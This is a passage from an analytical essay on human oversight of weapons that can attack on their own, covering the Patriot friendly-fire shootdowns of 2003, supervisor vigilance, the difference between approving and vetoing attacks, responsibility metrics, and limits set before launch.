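The second case involved supervision more clearly. After the Tornado shootdown, units put their launchers on standby. This let Patriot stay in automatic mode but kept it from firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a chance to take a second look. On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false track to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to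 ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order had the same effect as an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker but instead found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

US Central Command described the error differently, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. It said the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and headquarters then marked the jet's flight path as a missile track. In both accounts, the battery and its headquarters agreed that there was a missile when there was none, so their agreement did not protect the pilot.

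### What the inquiries concluded about supervision

Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had not been negligent and had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes, along with training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

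In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch, since it thought there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. The Army's own findings partly support him. By his account, its board also called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard", which is hard to reconcile with placing much of the blame on one officer.

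The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence over the whole war a substantial success because the system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, and none caused damage. But the panel also found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control.

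When flights far outnumber missiles, a system can be right nearly all the time and still be dangerous, because even a tiny rate of false identification can produce a large share of wrong attacks. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but two of the eleven American Patriot engagements in the war, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The supervisor therefore has to look for an extremely rare mistake.

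### Why people are bad at watching machines

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had been studying vigilance during long, dull watches since the Second World War. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. This fall in detection over time is called the *vigilance decrement*. It makes a supervisor less likely to notice a problem, which is the first requirement of a useful veto.

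An attentive supervisor can still lose *situation awareness*, which the psychologist Mica Endsley defines as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A Patriot operator might see a track on the screen (perception), realise that it follows the return route of friendly jets (understanding), and expect it to turn towards the airfield (projection). An operator who sees the track but doesn't understand what it means has little basis for stopping an attack on it.

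The *out-of-the-loop performance problem* is what happens when such a person has to take over. Its name can mislead here, because it describes someone who has lost touch with the task, which can happen to a supervisor who is formally on the loop. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris asked people to make navigation decisions for car journeys with help from an expert system, a program that recommended choices. They compared five arrangements:

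1. The person decided alone.
2. The program gave recommendations.
3. The program acted if the person consented.
4. The program acted unless the person vetoed it.
5. The program did everything.

The expert system then failed, and everyone had to continue by hand. People who had worked under full automation took longer to make decisions. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Partial automation caused less of a problem. Endsley and Kiris thought the problem came mainly from the change from working actively with information to receiving it passively.

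The task was very different from combat, and one of the intermediate arrangements gave the person a veto. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against removing people than against having them supervise. But it does show that people can keep seeing the right information while losing track of what it means, which would leave them poorly placed to stop a missile.

Over months and years, supervisors can also lose the skills they need to intervene. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace this idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the unusual situations where the operator's help matters most. The Army made this worse after 1991 by cutting the training and experience of its Patriot crews. Hawley concludes that an automated system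 with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Automation bias may also keep the crew from using even the time it has.

Some organisations do keep people alert in dangerous, unpredictable work. Hawley mentions air traffic control, nuclear submarines and flight operations on aircraft carriers, where people stay wary of small errors. But air traffic controllers get constant practice because they direct aircraft throughout their shifts, whereas a Patriot supervisor may watch the system for a whole deployment without it making a mistake.

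### How many systems can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can handle *fan-out*. They estimate it by dividing the time a robot can work safely without attention by the time a person needs to deal with it, then adding one. If a drone can fly alone for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can handle 300 ÷ 30 + 1, or eleven drones.

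Fan-out assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. Vetoing attacks becomes difficult when several drones select targets at once, as in the example of the six missiles. A person who can manage eleven drones on patrol may be able to check only one of eleven simultaneous attacks.

In field tests of patrolling and searching, one person has directed a large swarm of robots. The tests were part of OFFSET, an American military research programme that held its last field exercise in 2021, and the swarm had more than 100 ground and air robots. Julie Adams and colleagues estimated from body sensors that the commander was overloaded only briefly. But the commander gave missions to groups of robots and did not check every robot's decisions. Directing a swarm this way is much easier than reviewing 100 proposed killings.

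More recent evidence comes from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research on the people who oversee them. Agents produce plans, messages and actions faster than users can properly review them. Agents also ask for permission so often that some users stop paying attention to what they approve (approval fatigue). Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that its code is correct because it passed automatic tests.

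Mitchell and colleagues' position paper does not offer a safe number of agents per person. Its evidence applies only in part to weapons, because a programmer can often undo an agent's mistake. In both settings, though, each extra agent or drone adds decisions to check, while the supervisor's reading speed stays the same. There is still little public evidence on people supervising several armed drones. A convincing test would have several drones attack at once, include some false targets, and run long enough for the supervisor to get bored.

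### Remedies and what they cost in speed

Alerts are the obvious way to help supervisors notice problems. An alert takes almost no time, but the supervisor has to review each one, and in the example above a single false alarm would use up the supervisor's 22 seconds. Too many false alarms can also make people give up on the system. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe a study of an automatic system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground. One pilot in the study thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

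A more basic limit of alerts is that a computer won't flag a wrong classification that it rates as highly certain. The crew facing the Tornado got an alarm that wrongly identified the aircraft as a missile. An alert about that error would have had to draw on another source, such as a flight plan or a second radar. Cameras can also help operators catch errors. Bode and Watts quote Thales, the maker of the Crotale air-defence system, on an infrared camera that lets operators see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. Looking at the picture takes time, but probably less than working out the same thing from radar data.

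Armed forces can also plan points at which a person re-enters the decision. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, recommends building these into future autonomous weapons. Their example is the Soviet officer who received a computer warning of incoming American missiles and declined to report it as a real attack. This is a good argument for human judgement but a weaker one for the veto, because no weapon was going to launch automatically unless he intervened. A supervisor with the same doubts has to overrule a weapon that is already attacking.

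Jensen and Sharp expect people to hesitate before overriding a weapon, especially one with a good record. They want commanders to encourage overrides when circumstances call for them, but also to hold people responsible for unjustified ones. The second policy could easily undermine the first. A supervisor who wrongly stops an interceptor may lose a ship and face an inquiry, while one who lets the weapon continue can often say that the computer identified a threat.

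A planned pause also takes time from the defence: in the example, one 22-second pause uses about half of the 43 seconds available. The weapon holds fire during the pause, so the person is in the loop for those seconds. Designers could lose less time by pausing only for doubtful targets, such as a track that no other radar confirms. They would also have to ensure operators understand how the pause ends. In 2003, keeping the launchers on standby was a planned pause, but an order meant to prepare them ended the pause and caused a missile to launch.

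After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its authorisation for every engagement. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive before units can get permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

Better training doesn't slow crews down during an attack, but it takes a lot of time beforehand. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they know when to distrust the system, and to stay in the job long enough to become experts. Since 2003, the Army has taught trainees to question Patriot's classifications, but it has not made their training much longer. In a test of new software a few years after the war, Hawley's team still saw crews make the kinds of mistakes that had led to the shootdowns. In 2017, he reported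 similar errors from later tests.

Giving each person fewer systems is the most direct remedy for overload. If six supervisors each review one missile, all six reviews in the example end after 22 seconds. If dividing up the tracks takes another five seconds, about 16 seconds remain. This requires five more trained people on every shift, and it doesn't reduce boredom, because most of them will spend nearly all their time waiting.

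An army could instead keep one supervisor and make its weapons attack one at a time. This would fail against six incoming missiles, because the reviews would take 132 seconds and the missiles would arrive after 43. For six drones hunting parked trucks, it would delay the last attack by about two minutes. Some trucks might drive away in that time, but the delay would not leave anyone undefended. Time pressure therefore justifies a supervised Phalanx much better than it justifies a supervised drone that can circle and wait.

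## How far approval and supervision differ

An officer who approves attacks and one who supervises them may see the same target on the same screen and have the same few seconds to act. The approving officer must press a button for the attack to go ahead, while the supervising officer presses one only to stop it. The case for naming these roles separately depends on how much this difference changes what the weapon hits, and on whether people mean the same thing by the names.

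### Rival meanings of the loop terms

Approval and supervision often don't differ. Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation the person is there to prevent unintended harm, in weapons to authorise important actions, and in machine learning to give responses that help train the model. Control engineering has an older sense, in which the person in the loop steers by hand the whole time, so an operator who approves one launch an hour isn't in the loop. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, report that the United States avoided the word "control" in its 2012 directive partly because it could suggest constant manual input.

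Lawyers and officials also disagree about what "in the loop" means. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case against such terms, collects several of their definitions. The former judge James Baker thinks a human is always in the loop, because somebody wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. Baker would therefore count a commander who launches a Harpy to hunt for radars as in the loop, and Rasmussen would not. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price include anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, so a supervisor can count as their "human in the loop".

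Civilian writers use further variants of these terms. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses "on the loop" for supervising low-risk systems, a definition that would exclude every automatic gun on a warship. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) replaces "out of the loop" with "over the loop", meaning that people set the objectives and review overall performance.

Even people who agree on a definition can apply it differently, because the label depends on which process they mean. The magazine Providence gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A fighter pilot finds an aircraft on radar, identifies it as hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set region of the sky, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. A person is in the loop if the loop includes the pilot's decision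 to attack, but out of it if the loop is only the missile's choice of course.

Specifying which decision the human makes solves most of this problem. The dispute over autonomous weapons concerns the decision to attack a particular target, so a pilot who fires an AMRAAM at a chosen target is in the loop, however the missile steers. This distinction also helps with the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside its fighters. The Air Force's secretary said in 2022 that the human pilot would be "calling plays" for them, and DiNapoli asks whether calling a play puts the pilot in the loop. It does if the play is to attack a particular aircraft, but not if the play is to clear an area and the jets choose what to attack there.

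### What the default changes

For the same decision, approval and supervision differ mainly in what happens if the human does nothing. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A machine proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. The officer is inattentive 30% of the time. When attentive, the officer catches 80% of the errors and lets every valid attack go ahead.

When supervising, the officer is attentive for 70 of the 100 wrong targets and stops the attacks on 56 of them. The weapon attacks the other 14, plus the 30 that come up while the officer isn't paying attention, for a total of 44 wrongful attacks.

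Under approval, the result depends on how the officer is inattentive. An officer who stops responding gives no consent, so the weapon attacks neither those 30 wrong targets nor the 270 valid ones that come up during the same lapses. But if the officer keeps clicking "approve" without looking, the weapon attacks all 300.

| Per 1,000 proposals | Wrongful attacks | Valid attacks | Valid attacks blocked |
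|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 44 | 900 | 0 |
| Approval, inattentive officer withholds consent | 14 | 630 | 270 |
| Approval, inattentive officer clicks "approve" | 44 | 900 | 0 |

The default matters only when the person fails to act, so an officer who was always attentive would let through 20 wrongful attacks in either role.

The default is also a crude safeguard, because it blocks good and bad proposals alike. In the example it blocks nine valid attacks for every wrongful one, the same ratio as in the machine's proposals. If only 1% of the proposals were wrong, it would block 99 valid attacks for every wrongful one. That trade-off may still be good if the targets are parked trucks and the mistaken attacks would hit schools, but it would be terrible for a ship under missile attack.

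Approval has its surest advantage over supervision when communications fail. If jamming, rather than inattention, cut the officer off from 30% of the proposals, nobody could click "approve" by habit, and approval would reliably prevent the 30 wrongful attacks. A bored officer who is still connected may approve them anyway.

The example assumes that officers are equally inattentive in both roles, which may be false. If watching passively made supervisors inattentive half the time, they would let through 60 wrongful attacks instead of 44. Having to respond might keep approvers more alert, or a stream of requests might train them to approve automatically. The example also assumes that an attentive officer always reaches a decision in time. If an officer is still unsure when time runs out, a supervised weapon attacks and a weapon that needs approval holds fire, just as if the officer had been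 inattentive.

### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a weapon does. They call this causal responsibility. It concerns influence, not blame, which is a separate moral question. For a weapon that labels objects and leaves the final choice to a person, their formula is:

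Responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

X is the person's choice to attack or not, and Y is the machine's label, "target" or "not a target". H is entropy, which measures how hard something is to predict. If the chance of an attack is p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when both choices are equally likely and 0 when the choice is certain.

H(X) measures how unpredictable the person's choices are overall, and H(X|Y) measures how unpredictable they remain, on average, once the machine's label is known. The ratio H(X|Y)/H(X) is 0 if the person always follows the label and 1 if their choices are unrelated to it.

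To apply this to the officer in the example, suppose the machine examined 2,000 objects, proposed attacking 1,000 and rejected the rest, which nobody attacked. A fully attentive officer lets 920 attacks go ahead, of which 900 are valid and 20 are wrongful.

1. Across all 2,000 objects, the chance of an attack is 46%, so H(X) is 0.995 bits.
2. Among the rejected objects, the chance is zero, so the entropy is 0.
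3. Among the proposed objects, the chance is 92%, so the entropy is 0.402 bits.
4. The average of the two halves, H(X|Y), is 0.201 bits.
5. Responsibility is 0.201 ÷ 0.995, or about 20%.

Whether this officer approves or supervises makes no difference, since 920 attacks go ahead either way. Douer and Meyer find the same in their own model of a weapon. In both roles, the person combines the machine's label with other information and then chooses, so the person can get the same score in either role "when neglecting temporal aspects". They conclude that the two roles are not always as different as people think.

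That finding depends heavily on the assumption that the person is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and always makes a choice, which means the default never takes effect.

When the 30% inattention is included again, the supervisor and the approver who clicks without looking both score 16%, while the approver who withholds consent during lapses scores 52%. Blocking 300 proposals at random makes the outcome much harder to predict from the machine's label, and all of that unpredictability counts as the person's contribution under the formula. An officer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would therefore score 100%, while one who checked every target independently and always found the machine right would score zero, the same as one who never looked.

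An officer can also make a valuable contribution and still score low. The fully attentive officer scores only 20% but has prevented 80 of the 100 wrongful attacks.

The model is more useful for showing what makes a person's influence grow or shrink. Douer and Meyer describe the person and the machine by their sensitivity, meaning how well each can tell targets from other objects. In their main example, one object in five is a target. The person's score falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and approaches zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the person scores 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor.

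Differences in values can outweigh differences in skill. Suppose the designers set the machine to accept almost any number of false alarms rather than miss a missile, while the operator cares more about not hitting an airliner. The operator then has reason to overrule the machine more often, even though the machine is better at telling missiles from airliners. In one case, with a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, a large difference in values raised the operator's score from under 10% to 40–50%. The loop labels don't show whether the operator shares the priorities built into the machine.

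Douer and Meyer think that simple demands for a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They see a choice, as machines improve, between removing the operator and limiting the automation, because a compromise could leave people in place merely to satisfy a regulation. That danger is real, but a falling score doesn't prove that this has happened, because the score also falls when a better machine leaves fewer mistakes for a person to catch.

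### What happened when students took the test

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did. Sixty students in Tel Aviv acted as factory inspectors. They saw a rectangle on a screen and had to accept it as intact or reject it as defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified the item.

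The experimenters made the task harder for half the students by increasing the overlap. Every student did 100 trials with a weak machine and 100 with a strong one. The first 50 trials with each machine were mainly for learning.

| Student's ability | Machine's ability | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
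| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task with a strong machine. When the machine weighed mistakes as the students did, the predicted score was again 12%, and the students scored 43%. When it raised many false alarms to avoid missing defects, the predicted score was 73%, and the students scored 85%.

Predicted and measured scores had a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions. This is limited evidence that the predictions were accurate, because it compares only six averages, and two sets of numbers can rise and fall together without matching. The model was far off for weak students with a strong machine that had similar priorities.

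Those students trusted themselves too much and contributed more than the model predicted. In the first experiment, their combined sensitivity with the strong machine was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so they would have done better to copy the light. In the drone experiments, by contrast, most people gave way to a robot that was answering at random. Feedback may explain part of the difference, since the students learned after every trial whether they had been right and the drone operators never did.

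The students had to click "accept" or "reject" every time, so doing nothing was not an option. The experiments are therefore evidence about how people use advice, but not about whether approvers and supervisors behave differently. The scores are also averages over many decisions. A later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023), develops measures for a single past event, which an inquiry into one shootdown would need.

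### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, defend the distinction that Douer and Meyer play down. They call a person's involvement *constitutive* if the process cannot produce a decision without it, and *corrective* if the process produces decisions by itself but the person can prevent or change them. They compare a person in the first role to a gate and a person in the second to a switch. They propose using "in the loop" for constitutive involvement and "on the loop" for corrective involvement.

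Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role differs in kind between a weapon that acts with approval and one that acts unless vetoed, although these are neighbouring steps on the ten-level scale of automation. This distinction matches the one based on the default, and their definitions help with some awkward cases. An officer who signs off attacks without looking is still in the loop if the weapon can't fire without the signature. A supervisor who watches an attack and lets it continue has made no causal difference to that attack, although an attentive supervisor would have stopped a bad one.

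Their most useful step is to separate the position a person holds from how well that person oversees. They count someone as an overseer only if that person is prepared for the job and can monitor and intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risk. An approver who rubber-stamps every proposal is therefore not an overseer, even though the position is necessary. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts this distinction and reaches the same conclusion about approvals that have become routine.

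Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight is always corrective, so an approver who also looks for errors has two roles, one as part of the process and one as its overseer. This seems strained for weapons, because an officer who refuses to approve a strike on a civilian weather radar prevents the error just as an officer who vetoes it does. But they have a good reason for separating the roles, since someone whose job is to keep a process moving may lack the distance to find fault with it. They suggest having an independent person review the overall pattern of decisions. That person could notice, for instance, that one officer has approved 500 strikes in a row.

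They also ask how people form their judgements. In a *complementary* arrangement, the person could in principle reach the same judgement without the machine. In a *hybrid* one, the machine supplies part of what the person perceives or thinks with, as when a surgeon operates through a display that colours different kinds of tissue. An officer who checks a label against a separate photograph is in a complementary arrangement, while an operator who knows an aircraft only as a symbol on the weapon's own screen is arguably in a hybrid one. Both may have identical "approve" buttons, but only the officer can check the machine against another source.

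### Counting what the machine asks

A classification from 2025 ignores the default and looks at how much the person can shape the result. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow the idea of an oracle machine from the mathematics of computation. This is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their version the source is a person. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different results, and stopping the program doesn't count as a result. They distinguish three arrangements:

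- **Trivial monitoring:** the machine asks no real questions, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
- **Endpoint action:** the machine asks one real question at the end, and the answer becomes the result.
- **Involved interaction:** the machine asks more than one real question, possibly with no fixed limit, and works on each answer before asking the next.

Their example is a route planner. A driver who can only accept or reject one route is trivially monitoring it. Choosing among several routes is an endpoint action, and working out the journey with the program step by step is an involved interaction. (In mathematical terms, the three correspond to a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction.)

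Applied to weapons, the classification cuts across the other labels:

| Arrangement | Loop label | Baum and Laux | Chiodo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer must approve an attack on one proposed truck | In | Constitutive | Trivial monitoring |
| Officer can veto an attack on one truck | On | Corrective | Trivial monitoring |
| Officer must choose one of six trucks | In | Constitutive | Endpoint action |
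| Officer and software repeatedly revise the target, weapon and time | In | Constitutive | Involved interaction |

Unlike the loop labels, the table shows whether an officer can change a proposed strike. An officer may agree that a truck is a lawful target but want to use a smaller warhead or wait until the street is empty. The rule of precaution covers these choices. An officer who can only accept or reject the proposal must either refuse a strike that needed only a change or approve it as it stands.

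However, "trivial" is a poor word for the power to stop a weapon. An officer who rejects a strike may save people who would otherwise have died, while a driver who rejects a route only leaves the program without a result. Chiodo and colleagues call the power to stop a crucial safety role, but their mathematics does not count stopping as a result. It also puts approval and veto in the same class, although the 30 wrongful attacks in the earlier example depend on the difference between them.

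The formal classes are little guide to what people can manage. An officer could answer twenty yes-or-no questions but could not read the equivalent list of 1,048,576 options. Adding questions also has a drawback. According to Chiodo and colleagues, a long exchange makes it easier to see what went into a decision but harder to tell whose contribution caused the harm.

### Should people stop talking about the loop?

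DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop loop language, for four reasons:

1. People can't agree on where the loop begins and ends.
2. The terms set no standard for the person's involvement and apply equally to someone who is awake or asleep.
3. They draw attention to the operator and away from the people who designed and tested the machine.
4. They start from the machine's task and fit the human around it, although war is a human activity.

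Saying which decision is at issue largely solves the boundary problem that the AMRAAM illustrates, but the lack of a standard is more serious. DiNapoli gives the example of the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that some critics consider the operator out of the loop. Firlej and Taeihagh raise the same doubt about an imaginary weapon whose operator has very little time to veto an attack.

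DiNapoli also makes a strong case for looking beyond the operator. In 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's first report blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. An investigator who asked only who was in the loop might have missed the design's role in the collision.

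*Humanwashing* (2026) adds that the "human in the loop" metaphor doesn't explain how people and machines combine to reach a decision. It cites a review of more than a hundred studies, by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The weak students in Tel Aviv also did worse with the strong machine than the machine did alone, although the strong students did better with it than either did alone. The evidence doesn't support assuming that a system is safer because it has a human in the loop.

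DiNapoli would replace the loop terms with "meaningful human control", which he defines as the ability to understand and shape a system's outcomes. People can exercise it by designing and testing the system, by working as part of it, or by overseeing it. He says the last two are roughly what others call "in the loop" and "on the loop", so he keeps the distinction under new names. He also treats the vagueness of "meaningful human control" as a strength, though he objects to the vagueness of the loop terms. His definition could fit both an approver and a supervisor, so a commander couldn't tell from it what the weapon will do if the radio fails.

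The old terms still work well enough among people who share a context. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes a practitioner in defence surveillance whose national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. That requirement rules out an on-the-loop system, whatever the technology can do, and the label is a quick way to say so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* pairs each position with its usual weakness, so engineers can use the labels to know which failure to look for. Approvers start to rubber-stamp when there is too much to approve, supervisors lose vigilance, and people who review only overall performance discover individual harms late.

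It seems better to keep the terms as shorthand and not rely on them in rules or public assurances. A rule would need to name the decision, the default, the time allowed and the information the person will have. For example, according to Providence, the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promises a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording doesn't settle whether it would be enough for an analyst to glance at a computer's missile warning and pass it on.

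## Control set before launch: limits on target, place and time

The human decision that a rule requires can come before launch, when a commander sets what kinds of object a weapon may attack, in what area and for how long, and how many weapons to send. Once the weapon is out of contact, no one can approve or stop its attacks. It is unresolved whether the commander who set those limits is still in control at that point.

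### A mission order for the valley

The fullest scheme for setting such limits is in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. An autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger its attack, so the person who activates it doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The study describes three ways to reduce that uncertainty: limits on the weapon, control over the environment, and human interaction with the weapon during use.

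Suppose that helicopters have to cross a valley at 03:00, and that the enemy moves its air-defence radars around the valley every few hours. The commander sends four loitering weapons that home in on radar signals. The order, which is invented, might read like this:

| Instruction | Kind of control | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only signals from two listed models of military radar | Weapon | Hitting other equipment |
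| Stay inside a box of 10 by 6 km, and 1 km away from the village | Weapon | Hitting anything elsewhere |
| Search only from 02:00 to 02:40 | Weapon | Acting on old information |
| Use four weapons, each with one small warhead | Weapon | Repeated or widespread damage |
| When time runs out, disarm and come down in a marked empty field | Weapon | A stray armed weapon |
| Survey the valley at 01:30, and cancel if civilians are on the road | Environment | Civilians near a radar |
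| Watch by video while the link lasts, and abort if necessary | Human-machine interaction | Errors that nobody foresaw |

Armed forces have more control over the environment a weapon operates in when they hold the area, where they can declare exclusion zones at sea or put up fences and warning signs on land. In enemy-held territory, a commander can do little except choose where and when to use the weapon.

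Supervision takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads, plus one safety officer. By that formula, four weapons with one warhead each would need nine people.

A shorter time limit lowers the chance that the weapons encounter a civilian vehicle they would mistake for a target. Suppose that vehicles with equipment the weapons would mistake for a listed radar enter the box at random, on average once every 20 hours. The chance that at least one arrives during a search of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/20). That is about 3% for 40 minutes, 12% for two and a half hours and 39% for ten hours.

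A time limit can't correct a mistake that was there from the start, such as a civilian weather radar missing from the commander's map. A cruise missile aimed at fixed coordinates has about the tightest possible limit on place, and the UN mission concluded that two such missiles hit the school in Minab.

Boulanin and colleagues want users to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects where it is used, and to exercise their own judgement and intent in each attack. They think this takes a mix of all three kinds of control. They expect some human supervision or direct control to be necessary in all circumstances for weapons that target people, because a soldier may surrender at any moment. They think supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances if the weapon targets objects.

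Jamming makes the mix harder to achieve because it can remove supervision altogether. Boulanin and colleagues say that commanders who expect jamming should rely more on other measures, such as narrow target types and fail-safes. But jamming is often heaviest where the enemy holds the ground, which is also where an attacker has the least control over the environment, so a commander there may have only the first kind of control left.

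### Wood's argument for control without supervision

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) defends a stronger claim, that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can watch or stop it. He is answering groups such as Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, which have called for human control over individual attacks. Wood considers that demand a ban in disguise. No out-of-the-loop weapon could satisfy it, and he thinks it would also forbid missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. His argument runs roughly as follows:

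1. People control many weapons that they can't supervise or recall after use, such as anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and missiles that guide themselves.
2. Control therefore doesn't have to be simultaneous with the attack.
3. Machines don't decide anything. They run processes on settings that people have chosen.
4. A competent user who restricts the targets, place and time can reasonably foresee what the weapon might attack.
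5. When the weapon attacks within those limits, it carries out what the user decided, and so extends the user's will.
6. A weapon that extends its user's will is under meaningful human control.

Wood gives the example of a combatant who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14. The weapon finds vehicles by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, so the combatant keeps it away from building sites and sends it at night, when few civilians will be driving heavy machinery. The combatant could also add a camera, require several sensors to agree, or load a list of markings that the weapon must never attack.

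If the weapon still hits a bulldozer, Wood thinks the combatant was in control, because they knew of the risk and accepted it. He compares the combatant to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing civilians might be inside. He says, using Sean Welsh's terms, that people need to be in the "policy loop", where they set the weapon's rules, but don't need to be in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them.

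In making this argument, Wood assumes that users act in good faith and understand the weapon's weaknesses. He excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because their users could no longer foresee what the weapons would do.

The first two premises are hard to deny. The trouble is how little Wood requires for control. He says a person who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of it and is using that control criminally. By that standard, a commander can have control over a weapon and still use it recklessly. Wood accepts this, and says he is not making a positive case for autonomous weapons, since other rules may forbid a particular weapon or use. If his argument works, it removes one objection to out-of-the-loop weapons, that nobody controls them.

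The grenade comparison also makes the case look easier than it is. The soldier chooses a particular building and the grenade explodes within seconds, whereas the combatant in D-14 chooses a description and the weapon later finds whatever fits it. A tank whose crew is trying to surrender still fits the description. The combatant has made a judgement about armoured vehicles in that square but not about this particular tank, and the dispute is largely over whether the general judgement is enough. Armies have long acted on general judgements when laying mines, with some terrible results for civilians.

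### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood contrasts *will-extending* systems, which a person uses to carry out their own decision, with *will-offloading* systems, which make a recommendation that the person defers to. His main example of offloading is military decision-support software, which would include programs like Maven that recommend targets.

Wood's view reverses the usual ranking of the loop roles. On his view, an officer who approves every strike by deferring to software has no meaningful control, while a commander who launches a weapon nobody can recall may have full control. The drone experiments give some support to his view of the officer, since most participants changed their minds when a robot disagreed at random.

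Wood's view of the commander is less secure, because the commander's limits may come from a machine too. If software reports that D-14 is full of enemy tanks, and the commander glances at the report and launches, the commander has offloaded the decision before the weapon leaves the ground. Wood acknowledges that design and training affect whether decision-support software leads people to offload their will. The same is true of autonomous weapons, so the distinction is better for classifying how machines are used than for classifying the machines. An inquiry into a bad strike would have to find out what the commander had considered before setting the limits.

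### Making the earlier judgement a real one

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes recording this earlier thinking in an *advance control directive*. The name comes from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Devitt intends the control directive for operations that are too fast for people to follow or too slow to hold their attention.

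The commander would prepare with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow a fast operation down in simulation, so that people could work through each choice, and speed up a slow one, such as a long undersea patrol. The commander would then sign a directive stating, among other things:

- what the system can do, and in what terrain and weather;
- which missions it may carry out, and under what legal obligations;
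- the commander's goals and the risks the commander will accept;
- who is responsible for each function;
- what the system must record for later review.

The planning would also cover inaction. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel should help a stranded boat if doing so would reveal its position.

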